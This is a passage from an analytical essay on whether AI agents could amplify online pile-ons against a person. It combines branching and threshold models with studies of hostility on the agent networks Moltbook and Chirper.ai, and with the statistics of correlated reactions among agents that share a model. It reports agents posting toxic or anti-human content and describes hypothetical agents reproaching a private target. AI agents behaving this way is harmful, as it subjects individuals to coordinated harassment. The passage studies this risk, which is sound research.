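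Half of the increase therefore comes from people who would otherwise have stayed out. If a platform deleted every agent post the next day, 8.75 hostile human posts would remain, instead of the five there would have been without agents.

The same agents have very different effects in different threads:

| k_HH | Total with people only | Human posts with agents | Agent posts | Total with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
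| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8.75 | 3.75 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 100 |

When people in a thread hardly provoke one another, the agents add little beyond their own posts. When k_HH is 0.9, the agents multiply the total by ten, and at about 0.914 the thread reaches the tipping point.

Agents can also shrink a cascade. Suppose their questions and posts explaining the burst pipe lower k_HH from 0.8 to 0.7. Some agents still sometimes turn hostile, so let k_AH be 0.05, k_HA 0.2 and k_AA 0.1. The reproduction number falls to about 0.72 and the expected total to about 3.65 posts, of which 3.46 are human.

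Almost all of this benefit comes from the change in how people treat one another. If the same mild agents left k_HH at 0.8, the total would rise slightly, to about 5.6. They would have to bring k_HH below about 0.78 to make the cascade smaller than it would be without them. The more hostile agents in the earlier example would have to bring it below about 0.63. Whether agents amplify or dampen an episode therefore depends on how often they join in, how people respond to them and how their presence changes the way people treat each other, all of which can in principle be measured.

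### Measured values

Researchers have estimated k for several kinds of online cascade, mostly for sharing rather than hostile replies. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed who had retweeted whom in two collections of cascades. On average, each retweet led to 0.46 further retweets in 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage, and to 0.90 in 39,547 cascades of web links. The figure for links may be too high, because the collection method favoured links that had spread widely.

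In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) estimated medians in the same range for two politically heated hashtags: 0.75 for #climatescam and 0.44 for #americafirst. They counted every post under each hashtag, hostile or not, and assumed that harmful posts spread the same way as the rest.

Medvedev, Delvenne and Lambiotte (2018), in *Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards*, give a formula simple enough to use by hand. They treat the opening post separately, because it draws many more replies than any comment does, and estimate k for the comments as

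k = 1 − (replies made directly to the opening post)/(all replies)

If 900 of 1,000 replies answer the opening post, only 100 answer another reply, so k is 0.1.

The same calculation works for reposts. Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, reconstructed three cascades of hateful posts on the social network Bluesky and one about entertainment. From Huang's counts, k is about 0.07 to 0.16 for the hateful cascades and 0.74 for the entertainment one. Most people who spread the hateful posts reposted the original directly, so these cascades were large mainly because the original reached many people. If pile-ons spread the same way, agents that provoke others would matter less than agents that show the original post to more people.

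Three other hateful cascades in the same study used more openly hateful language, and most of the people who reposted them did not share the hostile stance. For these, k is roughly 0.56 to 0.82. A crowd objecting to a post is more like a pile-on than a crowd approving of it is, so the higher values may be more relevant, but three cases are too few to tell.

All these values are below 1, partly because of the methods used. Medvedev and colleagues' formula gives a value below 1 for every finished thread, because at least one reply must answer the opening post. Schneider and Rizoiu assume a value below 1 because retweet cascades eventually die out. A pile-on could therefore have a k above 1 for its first two hours and still have an overall value of 0.8.

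Some online crazes have had reproduction numbers above 1. Kucharski (2016), in *Modelling the transmission dynamics of online social contagion*, estimated values of 1.9 to 2.5 for four games that spread in Britain in 2014 and 2015, including the ice bucket challenge. Players nominated the next players by name, which pile-ons don't normally require. Even at these values, Kucharski estimated that only 48% to 60% of first cases would lead to a major outbreak.

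Fitted values can also be badly wrong. In *The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic* (2020), a standard epidemic model gave a reproduction number of about 100 for Instagram, because the number of people posting about the virus rose too abruptly for the model to fit.

### Does one hostile post cause the next?

An abrupt jump often means that many people have reacted separately to the same event, such as a television programme, and a model that ignores the event will misclassify the jump as contagion. *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* (2020) addresses this by estimating the outside influence and the chain reaction together. For discussions on Reddit, its estimate of the outside influence agreed well with the rate at which people made first comments.

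Hostile posts often appear together. In *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025), 53% of 202 toxic conversations on a site for programmers contained more than one toxic comment. This doesn't show that one toxic comment caused another, because the dispute itself could have provoked each of them.

Interventions provide better evidence. For *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico ran a randomised experiment in which Twitter asked people who were about to post something offensive to reconsider. Many revised or deleted the tweet, and prompted users' tweets also drew fewer offensive replies, as expected if k_HH is above zero. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that moderating Facebook comments reduced rule-breaking by other users in the same thread.

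Two randomised trials on another platform found no such effect. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, tested filters on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each trial. The filter in the second trial cut views of offensive posts by 95%, yet users with the filter wrote roughly as much offensive content as users without it.

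This result weakens the idea that seeing hostility is enough to make people hostile, but it may not apply to a pile-on. In the first trial, users without the filter each saw only about two reported offensive comments in a month, so there was little for a filter to prevent. Nextdoor members also join with their real names and addresses. By contrast, someone who opens Ruth's thread at noon sees hundreds of reproaches from strangers at once.

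Nobody has published comparable estimates of k_HA and k_AH for AI agents in a pile-on, but a method for estimating them exists. *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations* (2019) modelled how posts of an image in one online community, such as a group of Russian troll accounts, raised the rate of posting in others. The model gives only a probability that one post caused another. A platform could get more reliable estimates by hiding agents' replies in a random half of threads and comparing what people wrote in the two halves.

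### People who wait for others

In the branching model, every hostile post has the same average effect, whether it is the second or the tenth. But some people join only after enough others have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does.

Suppose ten people are looking at Ruth's photograph, and their thresholds are 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Each person will criticise her once that many others have, but nobody will go first, so no criticism appears. If two agents post criticism, none of the ten people joins in, because the lowest threshold is 3.

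Adding a third agent changes the outcome, and all ten people end up criticising Ruth, although only the three agents posted without waiting for anyone. The two people with a threshold of three join first, which makes five critics, including the agents. Those with thresholds of four and five follow, which makes eight, and then those with six, seven and eight, which makes eleven. The last two people then join.

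A calming agent could have an equally large effect. If it asked what happened to the books, and this raised the thresholds of the two people most ready to join in from three to six, the three hostile agents would not be enough to draw anyone in, because the lowest remaining threshold would be four.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for everyone in a group to join: the number of people whose threshold is at or below any given level of participation must always exceed that level. The paper repeats Granovetter's example of two crowds of 100 people. In one, the thresholds run 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, and everybody joins. In the other, the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, and the cascade stops after one person. The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer who saw only the results would misjudge how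 angry each had been.

Real people don't follow their thresholds this consistently. When Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people join a little early or late by chance, small gaps in the thresholds mattered much less, and some groups started even though nobody in them was willing to go first. These effects were stronger in larger groups. Three agents may therefore be decisive among ten people but unnecessary among 60,000 followers, where somebody will probably go first anyway.

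Some evidence suggests that automated accounts can exploit thresholds. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers ran 39 coordinated Twitter bots, attracted followers and tracked how people retweeted the bots' messages. It reports evidence of complex contagion, in which exposure to several sources has an effect that repeated exposure to one source does not explain. The experiment measured sharing, not condemnation, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how many agents a pile-on would need.

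### What the models leave out

Neither model includes time, so neither shows that agents could make a pile-on faster without making it larger. With k_HH at 0.8, about 90% of the expected total posts arrive within the first ten generations. Those ten generations take about five hours if each lasts half an hour, but less than two hours if agents and alerts shorten each one to ten minutes.

People's limited attention should limit the effect of adding many agents. Gleeson and colleagues' model fit their retweet data better when it assumed that people who follow more accounts are less likely to retweet any one message. As agents post more, each of their messages is likely to reach fewer readers, so k_HA should fall. The agents' posts could also crowd out people's hostile posts. Programs can read far more than people can, so k_AH need not fall in the same way.

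People also get tired of a quarrel, and most have only one thing to say. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) found that when the first reply to a toxic tweet was also toxic, the rest of the conversation was more toxic but involved fewer people relative to its length. Hostility can therefore reduce a growing crowd to a few people arguing. Agents don't tire, but their exchanges can still be short. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that reply chains on Moltbook, the network for agents, were typically only three deep.

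Moderators reduce k by removing a post before it has drawn all its replies. According to Schneider and Rizoiu's model, removing harmful posts after 24 hours would prevent 29% of the harmful posts under #climatescam and 13% of those under #americafirst. This corresponds to k falling from 0.75 to about 0.65 for #climatescam and from 0.44 to about 0.35 for #americafirst. The drop in k is similar for both, but the share of harmful posts prevented is about twice as large for #climatescam, where k started higher.

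Ranking algorithms can change k during a cascade. Solferino's theoretical model in *Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (2026) assumes that hateful content spreads faster the more strongly a platform's algorithm promotes it, so enough promotion can push the reproduction number above 1. Huang's data are consistent with feeds helping to spread hateful content, since links between followers could account for at most 8% to 24% of each of the three directly reposted hateful cascades, compared with 87% of the entertainment one. If an algorithm counts agents' likes and replies as engagement, agents could raise k_HH even when nobody reads what they write.

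Sympathy for the target would lower k_HH as the thread grows, since observers in Sawaoka and Monin's experiments thought worse of each critic when there were many. An agent doesn't feel that sympathy, but its model may still produce milder replies to a thread full of abuse. If so, k_AH would also fall as a pile-on grew, and the agents would add least when Ruth was receiving the most messages.

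## How agents answer hostility on networks of their own

Applying the branching model to agents requires knowing how often a hostile post by one agent leads another agent to write one. This is easiest to measure on AI-only networks, where agents officially hold every posting account. Researchers have large datasets from two such networks, Chirper.ai and Moltbook. Chirper.ai opened in 2023 and works much like Twitter. A person describes a character, and a language model posts and comments as that character. Moltbook opened in January 2026 and is closer to Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, while people may only watch.

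The results from the two networks seem to conflict. On Moltbook, most replies to negative posts are neutral. On Chirper.ai, researchers concluded that agents become more likely to write toxic comments as they encounter more toxic posts. Part of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers counted, and part probably comes from differences in the models, the software and the people behind the accounts.

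### Negative posts, neutral replies

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben Chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analysed 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from Moltbook's first hundred days. A classifier labelled each text negative, neutral or positive, and agreed with human judgement on 84% of 300 test items. Negative posts received 1.54 comments on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts (0.43). Positive posts received 0.38.

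The researchers then paired each comment with the post or comment it answered:

| Text being answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

They call the pattern in the top row neutralisation, because replies to negative texts are mostly neutral. In the second row, replies to neutral texts were neutral slightly more often, which makes it doubtful that agents respond to negativity by calming things down, as the name suggests. Agents on Moltbook write neutral comments about half the time whatever they are answering, and a negative text mainly shifts the other half from positive towards negative.

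Multiplying 1.54 comments by 0.297 gives about 0.46 negative comments per negative post, compared with about 0.07 per neutral post. Negative posts get roughly six times as many negative comments mostly because they draw more comments of every kind. If k_AA were 0.46, hostility among agents alone would soon die out. Comments also draw far fewer responses than posts do. About 189,000 of the 1.5 million comments answered another comment, or 0.13 replies per comment.

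The figure of 0.46 negative comments per negative post is rough, partly because about a fifth of all comments on Moltbook are negative, so some would appear under negative posts by chance. When the researchers shuffled the replies at random, 19.6% of those assigned to negative texts were negative. At that rate, a negative post would collect 0.30 negative comments even if its tone made no difference, so its tone would account for only about 0.16. The most active agents also have a large effect on how often negative texts draw negative replies. Without the most active 10%, the share of replies to negative texts that were negative fell from 29.7% to 23.5%.

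Sentiment is also as poor a measure of outrage here as it was on Twitter. A reply telling an abusive agent to stop is negative even though it might help the target, and a calm sentence blaming someone may count as neutral.

Negativity showed little sign of spreading from one day to the next. The average sentiment of posts correlated with that of comments at 0.55 on the same day and 0.54 on the following day. If negativity spread with a delay, the second correlation should have been higher. The evidence that the network recovers from bad days is weaker. On the most negative tenth of days, posts averaged −0.079 on a scale from −1 to 1, and three days later they averaged −0.071. The average over the whole period was 0.011, so sentiment had moved less than a tenth of the way back to that average. That could be a slow recovery or a lasting change in what agents were posting about.

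### Insults and quarrels

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower measure of hostility that is closer to what happens in a pile-on. It combined ten public datasets covering 148,000 Moltbook agents, a million posts and three million comments up to the end of February 2026. A language model marked a text as "conflict" only if it contained confrontational, insulting or offensive language directed at someone else, so mere disagreement didn't count. By this measure, posts on Moltbook were about as hostile as posts on Reddit, but comments were much less hostile. Quarrels on Moltbook mostly didn't get worse in the comments, whereas human quarrels tend to.

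Hostility nevertheless tended to come in clusters. Hostile comments were nearly four times as common under posts with conflict as under posts without it (13.7% compared with 3.6%), though about 86% of the comments under posts with conflict were not hostile. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of the comments that followed were hostile too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Feng and colleagues' account of contagion is therefore compatible with Ben Chaabane and colleagues' account of neutralisation, because the first describes how much the rate of hostility rises and the second describes how low it remains.

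It is harder to say whether the opening caused the later hostility. A thread about a hated cryptocurrency could attract insults at every stage without any of them provoking the next. One quarrelsome agent could also have written most of them. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million Moltbook posts and 6.7 million comments. They found that in 39.5% of threads with comments, a single agent other than the thread's author had written more than half of the comments.

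The figures in Zerhoudi and colleagues' study fit the clustering reported by Feng and colleagues better than they fit the study's own conclusion. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes mainly from commenters rather than the posts they answer, because only 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under a toxic post. But only 3.1% of all texts in their collection were toxic. If posts that drew comments were toxic about as often as that, toxic comments appeared under toxic posts nearly ten times as often as chance would predict.

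Feng and colleagues also report that most hostile comments got no reply, which they interpret as agents disengaging from a quarrel. The lack of replies may have nothing to do with hostility, because hardly any comments on Moltbook get a reply. In their data, only 0.5% of conversations went beyond direct comments on the post.

Moltbook was more hostile in its first days than the later averages suggest. In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 44,376 posts from the last five days of January and classed 10.4% as toxic, meaning harassment, insults, hate speech or demeaning language. One of their examples comes about as close as any published example to an attack on an individual. After an agent called KingMolt declared itself the platform's ruler and demanded upvotes as pledges of loyalty, another agent wrote a long post mocking it as "king of braindead takes"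 and comparing it to people begging for followers in cryptocurrency chat groups.

The share of harmful posts peaked at 66.7% during an hour of heavy activity on 31 January. Agents may behave worse in a crowd, but a flood of posts from a few accounts could also produce that peak. One agent published 4,535 nearly identical posts, about a tenth of the collection, with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans", often less than ten seconds apart.

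Discussions on Moltbook are still less toxic on average than human discussions on Reddit, according to *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026). The researchers also gave agents human personas and had them discuss the same opening posts as the Reddit users. These agents were much less toxic than the people, though slightly more toxic than the agents on Moltbook. The comparison between the persona agents and the Reddit users is more informative because both groups discussed the same subjects.

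### Does toxic content make agents toxic?

Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, their study of Chirper.ai. They obtained 10.4 million posts and comments by about 75,000 agents and analysed the roughly 8 million in English. They could not see what each agent had read, so they counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it had commented on it. They scored every text with a toxicity classifier and called the top 10% toxic, so about a tenth of the texts would count as toxic however polite the network was, but they say that a fixed threshold gave the same findings.

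They found that the probability of a toxic response rose steadily with the number of posts an agent had answered, reaching nearly 100% by 150 posts. They take this as evidence that accumulated exposure changes what agents write. But an agent that has answered 150 posts has also had 150 chances to write something toxic, so the probability could rise even if exposure had no effect.

Suppose that exposure has no effect at all, and that every comment has a 5% chance of being toxic. The probability that an agent has written at least one toxic comment after n comments is then

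1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 40% after 10 comments, 92% after 50 and more than 99.9% after 150. The curve rises and levels off much like the reported one, although the agents in this example never change.

In the same paper, the probability also rose with the number of non-toxic posts an agent had answered. An agent's number of toxic responses correlated almost equally with the number of toxic posts (0.749) and non-toxic posts (0.745) it had answered. Both results are what one would expect if busy agents simply write more of everything.

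Coppolillo and colleagues also predicted with 87% accuracy whether an agent had ever written a toxic response, using only the number of toxic posts it had answered. Guessing "yes" every time would have been right for 61% of agents, so the count is clearly informative. But agents that have answered many toxic posts have usually written many comments, and the prediction doesn't separate the effect of answering toxic posts from the effect of commenting often.

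This objection does not apply to one result. For a given number of posts answered, agents were more likely to have responded toxically when the posts were toxic. This suggests that the tone of a post affects the reply, as on Moltbook. The choice of posts could also contribute, since an agent described as foul-mouthed may choose foul-mouthed posts to answer. About 68% of the descriptions of agents that had responded toxically contained no explicit request for toxic content. However, a description can encourage rudeness without asking for it, and some models produce rude replies with little encouragement.

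The paper also divides agents into those that mirror toxic posts and those that are toxic unprompted. It bases this on a strong negative correlation (−0.814) between the share of toxic posts that an agent answered toxically and the share of its toxic responses that were replies to harmless posts. Each additional toxic reply to a toxic post raises the first share and lowers the second, so some negative correlation would appear even if these two types of agent did not exist.

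A convincing test of cumulative exposure would compare the same agent's replies to similar posts before and after it had encountered a lot of abuse. Coppolillo and colleagues leave long-term studies like this to future research. Their study is reasonable evidence that agents on Chirper.ai matched the tone of what they answered, but it doesn't establish that abuse made them worse in the long run. Some of what they measured may not have been hostile, since most of the descriptions that requested toxic content asked for sexual material.

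### Different models

The two networks ran on different generations of models. On Chirper.ai, an open model called Nous-Capybara produced 48% of the content and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2022, produced 35%. Most of the rest came from other open models, including Dolphin and Spicyboros, whose makers had tuned them to refuse very few requests. GPT-4, the most capable model on the list, produced 0.3%.

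Moltbook's agents mostly used newer models, but nobody has a full list of which ones. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profile, and 89% of that group named Anthropic's Claude. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) attributes the agreeable tone on Moltbook to training that used people's ratings to reward cooperative answers, and adds that a strong enough instruction from the operator could override it.

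Experiments that change only the model support the idea that the choice of model matters. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), language models controlled the members of a simulated crowd, and alarm spread outwards from one frightened individual. The alarm died out with a different model, which recognised the signs of alarm but gave characters with different personalities much the same reactions. A calm minority reduced the panic a little but didn't prevent it. The experiment concerned fear in a physical crowd, so it is weak evidence for the size of any effect on insults.

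Someone who wants hostile agents can choose a model like those on Chirper.ai, even if most owners use milder ones. Moltbook's averages are therefore a better guide to agents whose owners have no target in mind than to agents an organiser has chosen to abuse someone.

### Spam and short threads

Much of Moltbook's neutrality comes from posts that hardly count as conversation. Feng and colleagues found that automated commands for trading a token under a scheme called "mbc-20" made up 57% of the posts in their collection, and 96% of all posts on 9 February 2026. These commands have no emotional tone, so a sentiment classifier should label them neutral, and they contain little to discuss.

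This inflates the contrast between negative and neutral posts. Feng and colleagues' percentage corresponds to about 600,000 token posts. If all of them were among Ben Chaabane and colleagues' 2.3 million neutral posts and received no comments, the other neutral posts averaged 0.58 comments each, and negative posts drew 2.7 times as many comments as those, not 3.6 times. Any token posts from March onwards would reduce the ratio further.

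Automatic commenting might explain why replies to negative posts were neutral, which spam posts don't directly explain. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the first comment on a post typically arrived within 55 seconds. Their classifier detected no argumentative connection, such as support or disagreement, in 64.6% of the cases where one text answered another. It was trained on human debates and may have missed some connections. Even so, many neutral replies probably came from agents that would have written much the same under any post. If an insulted agent's post gets an advertisement in reply, a sentiment classifier will count that as neutralisation even though no agent has calmed the dispute.

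Threads were also too short for quarrels to develop. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of the threads they examined, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that comments on Moltbook were mostly one-way, while Reddit users answered each other much more often. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes Moltbook's first three and a half days as a mix of parallel reactions and posts that drew little response.

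The software partly explains this. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, formerly Moltbot, which regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and has the model carry out the steps. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the checklist from an internet archive. Until about 1 March, it had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts, so an agent could be insulted without ever seeing the insult.

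Changes to these files had large effects. A limit on what new agents could do in their first 24 hours cut their first-day activity by 88%. Posts per day fell by 48% when a new version of the checklist included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed. General advice had little effect until it became a numbered step.

The quarrels on Moltbook may therefore be short more because of a line missing from a checklist than because of how language models respond to abuse. On an ordinary platform, an owner can easily have the agent fetch and answer every notification. The same model might then continue an argument that it would have dropped on Moltbook.

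### People behind the agents

Some of the hostility on Moltbook came from people. The site's exposed database let outsiders post as any agent, and Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be posing as AI agents. Owners could also tell their agents what to write.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while prompting by hand should make them uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

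These percentages are less reliable than they look because a script can also produce uneven timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents also posted at irregular intervals, but many acted in bursts with less than a second between actions, which no person could do by hand.

Li cites a 44-hour shutdown in early February as confirmation, because all agents needed new credentials afterwards and the irregular ones came back first. But elsewhere the paper says that regular agents increased after the same shutdown because they resumed before human operators returned, which contradicts the first explanation.

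Li's evidence about particular kinds of content is more persuasive. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. If the hostility had arisen from agents' conversations with one another, it should have returned when the agents did. Li traced six widely reported themes, including this hostility and a mock religion about lobsters, and none started with a clearly autonomous agent.

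Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in one part of the collection, almost all on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments typically arrived 12 seconds apart. An average over "all agents" can therefore mostly reflect one operator's script.

An account of how agents really behave should include human influence, because agents on ordinary platforms also have owners, and some owners will want conflict. Li's results suggest that agents left alone rarely started the dramatic hostility, but the results also show how quickly a few operators can fill a network with whatever content they choose.

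### Approval and disapproval

Likes teach people to express more outrage, and Feng and colleagues report that upvotes similarly influence what agents post. Among agents with the most karma, Moltbook's running total of approval, about 60% of posts came after the agent's most upvoted post. In a sample of 9,214 agents, posts also became less similar to the agent's description of itself after its most upvoted post, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256.

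Neither result shows that upvotes were the cause. An agent whose best post came early had more time to post afterwards. Among agents with less karma, the share of posts written after the peak fell to about 35%, so many of them posted less after it. Agents' content also drifted away from their descriptions during their first week, regardless of votes. An agent that joined the token trading in February would have drifted far from its description for reasons unrelated to upvotes.

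An upvote doesn't retrain the model behind an agent. It can only influence the agent's later posts if the program includes the vote count in what it sends to the model, or if the owner notices and changes the instructions. An agent that kept notes on which of its posts did well could learn to be cutting, as a person might. Nobody has shown this on Moltbook, and the study did not measure whether rewarded agents became more hostile.

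Two studies appear to contradict each other on whether agents enforce the norms of their communities. Feng and colleagues conclude that they do. When token commands flooded submolts devoted to other subjects, some agents objected, and one complained of "zero actual conversations". Of 886 posts discussing the flood, 305 were complaints. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 affected submolts where agents discussed the flood, and in 30 of the 60 unaffected submolts where they discussed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues, using data from a slightly longer period, found no evidence that agents enforce norms.

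Feng and colleagues counted verbal objections, while Zerhoudi and colleagues looked mainly for penalties and found very few. The 6.7 million comments in their collection received a total of 1,084 downvotes. The ten accounts that produced the most harmful material were responsible for 20.5% of it and received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Jiang and colleagues found that agents downvoted a post urging them to run a suspicious command, but it received only 100 downvotes.

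Agents on Moltbook could thus use the language of disapproval, but they did so too rarely to cause concern. The 305 complaints amount to about one for every 2,000 token posts, and they were about a practice rather than a particular offender. Human outrage becomes dangerous to an individual when thousands of people direct it at the same person, and the Moltbook studies contain no example of agents doing that of their own accord.

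### A human target

None of these studies observed how agents treat a person under attack. The hostile posts were written by and aimed at agents, or accounts presented as agents. The nearest evidence concerns humans as a group. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) searched a million Moltbook posts for sentences that generalised about humans. In each ten-day period, 40% to 46% of the judgements they identified were negative. The sentences that evaluated humans were mostly about competence, portraying people as slow, unreliable or limited. These generalisations are condescending, but they don't express moral outrage or name individuals.

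Xu and colleagues also looked for hostility towards outsiders among the agents. On human forums, newcomers from other communities often get a colder reception than regulars. On Moltbook, reception depended more on the author's visibility and the post's topic than on whether the author was an outsider. The finding concerns votes and comments on agents' posts, not judgements about a person accused of wrongdoing, so it may offer only limited reassurance to someone like Ruth Calder, who would be a stranger to most of the agents that found her post.

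A pile-on would also differ from the exchanges on Moltbook, where an agent answering an insult usually addresses the insult's author. Under the post that mocked Ruth, an agent would be answering someone who was angry about a third person, with hundreds of comments already agreeing. A polite reply could easily take the accuser's side. "Disposing of usable books raises legitimate questions about the school's judgement" contains no insult, and a classifier might well call it neutral. For Ruth, it would still be criticism from another stranger, and perhaps more damaging than an insult because the head teacher might take it seriously.

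Chakraborty and colleagues put agents into discussions with people, though not into a pile-on. Over four days, 221 students took part in nine discussion threads, some with agents and some without. The share of participants who received no reply was 63% without agents, 27% with agents, and 21% when the agents had personas. Most people would welcome more replies in an ordinary discussion, but in a thread condemning somebody, agents that responded as readily would give angry commenters answers they would otherwise not have received, and even a mild answer could keep them talking.

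## Whether many agents react alike to the same post

Quarrels between agents on Moltbook rarely lasted long enough to grow through replies, but a pile-on can happen without chains of replies. If 10,000 agents fetched the screenshot of Ruth Calder's photograph in the same hour and a tenth of them wrote to reproach her, she would get 1,000 messages, even if no agent had read another's reply. Without an organiser, the chance of this depends on how strongly the agents' reactions are correlated.

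### The arithmetic of correlated response

Suppose that N agents see a post and each has probability p of reacting with hostility. The expected number of hostile reactions is Np.

The variance, which measures how much the number changes from post to post, has two parts. Each agent contributes p(1 − p). Each ordered pair of agents, of which there are N(N − 1), contributes r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between any two agents' reactions. Adding these gives

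variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The correlation affects the variance but not the mean. If N is 10,000 and p is 0.01, the mean is 100 hostile reactions per post whatever r is, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) changes greatly:

| r | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

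If the agents are independent, nearly every post draws between 70 and 130 hostile reactions. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation is three times the mean. Because the number of reactions can't fall below zero, a few posts must draw a very large number. In the simplest pattern that fits, ten posts in eleven draw no hostile reactions and the eleventh draws about 1,090. In a smoother pattern with the same r, about half of all posts draw none and about one in forty draws more than 1,000.

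Agents that share a model can therefore concentrate hostility on a few people without increasing the average amount. A thousand reproaches at once could draw in people who would not have joined after only a hundred.

Agents that use the same model can still have a low r, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same post differently. If every post had the same 1% chance of provoking each copy, and the copies drew their answers independently, r would be zero. Correlation arises when something about a particular post raises or lowers the chance for all the copies together. People's reactions are correlated for the same reason, since a cruel remark angers most of those who read it. Agents would therefore make pile-ons more sudden than the same number of people would only if the agents' r were higher than the people's.

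The mix of models also matters. Suppose that r is 0.3 for two agents on the same model and zero for two agents on different models. If all 10,000 agents use one model, the standard deviation is about 545. If they are divided equally among ten models, the average correlation over all pairs falls to 0.03 and the standard deviation to about 170. Competition between AI companies would thus provide some protection if their models react differently.

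### Similar answers from different companies

Models from different companies often give similar answers even when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared these on a scale where 1 means practically the same. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

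Two answers to the same prompt have much in common even if they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of such pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original Artificial Hivemind study scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of their similarity. Nobody collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know whether people would have been more varied.

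Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the original study's best-known example, in which 25 models, asked for a metaphor about time, mostly produced variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". With 15 newer models, they found one dominant metaphor, the river, and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and in 90.2% of a set supplied by the original researchers. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so their criticism concerns how general the effect is. On this topic, both teams found that models from several companies strongly favoured the same idea.

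Neither study measured r. A model that answered every accusation with "I'd want to know more first" would score very high for similarity but never add to a pile-on. The studies do make it less likely that a thousand agents would each respond differently to Ruth's post. If most of them replied that a charity could have used the books, she would read that reproach hundreds of times.

### The same mistakes about the same people

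Research on errors comes closer to measuring r. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that models may become more alike as they improve.

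The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 people's résumés suited 30 jobs. They rated some of the pairs by hand, subtracted their ratings from each model's, and correlated the differences across models. The average correlation between two models was about 0.65, with no clear difference when both came from the same company. This is a rare measurement of how far models agree in misjudging individuals, but it probably overstates the agreement. Both models' errors were calculated from the same human rating, so whenever the human rater was too generous, both models appeared too harsh. If the human's and the models' errors were equally large and unrelated, this method would still give a correlation of 0.5.

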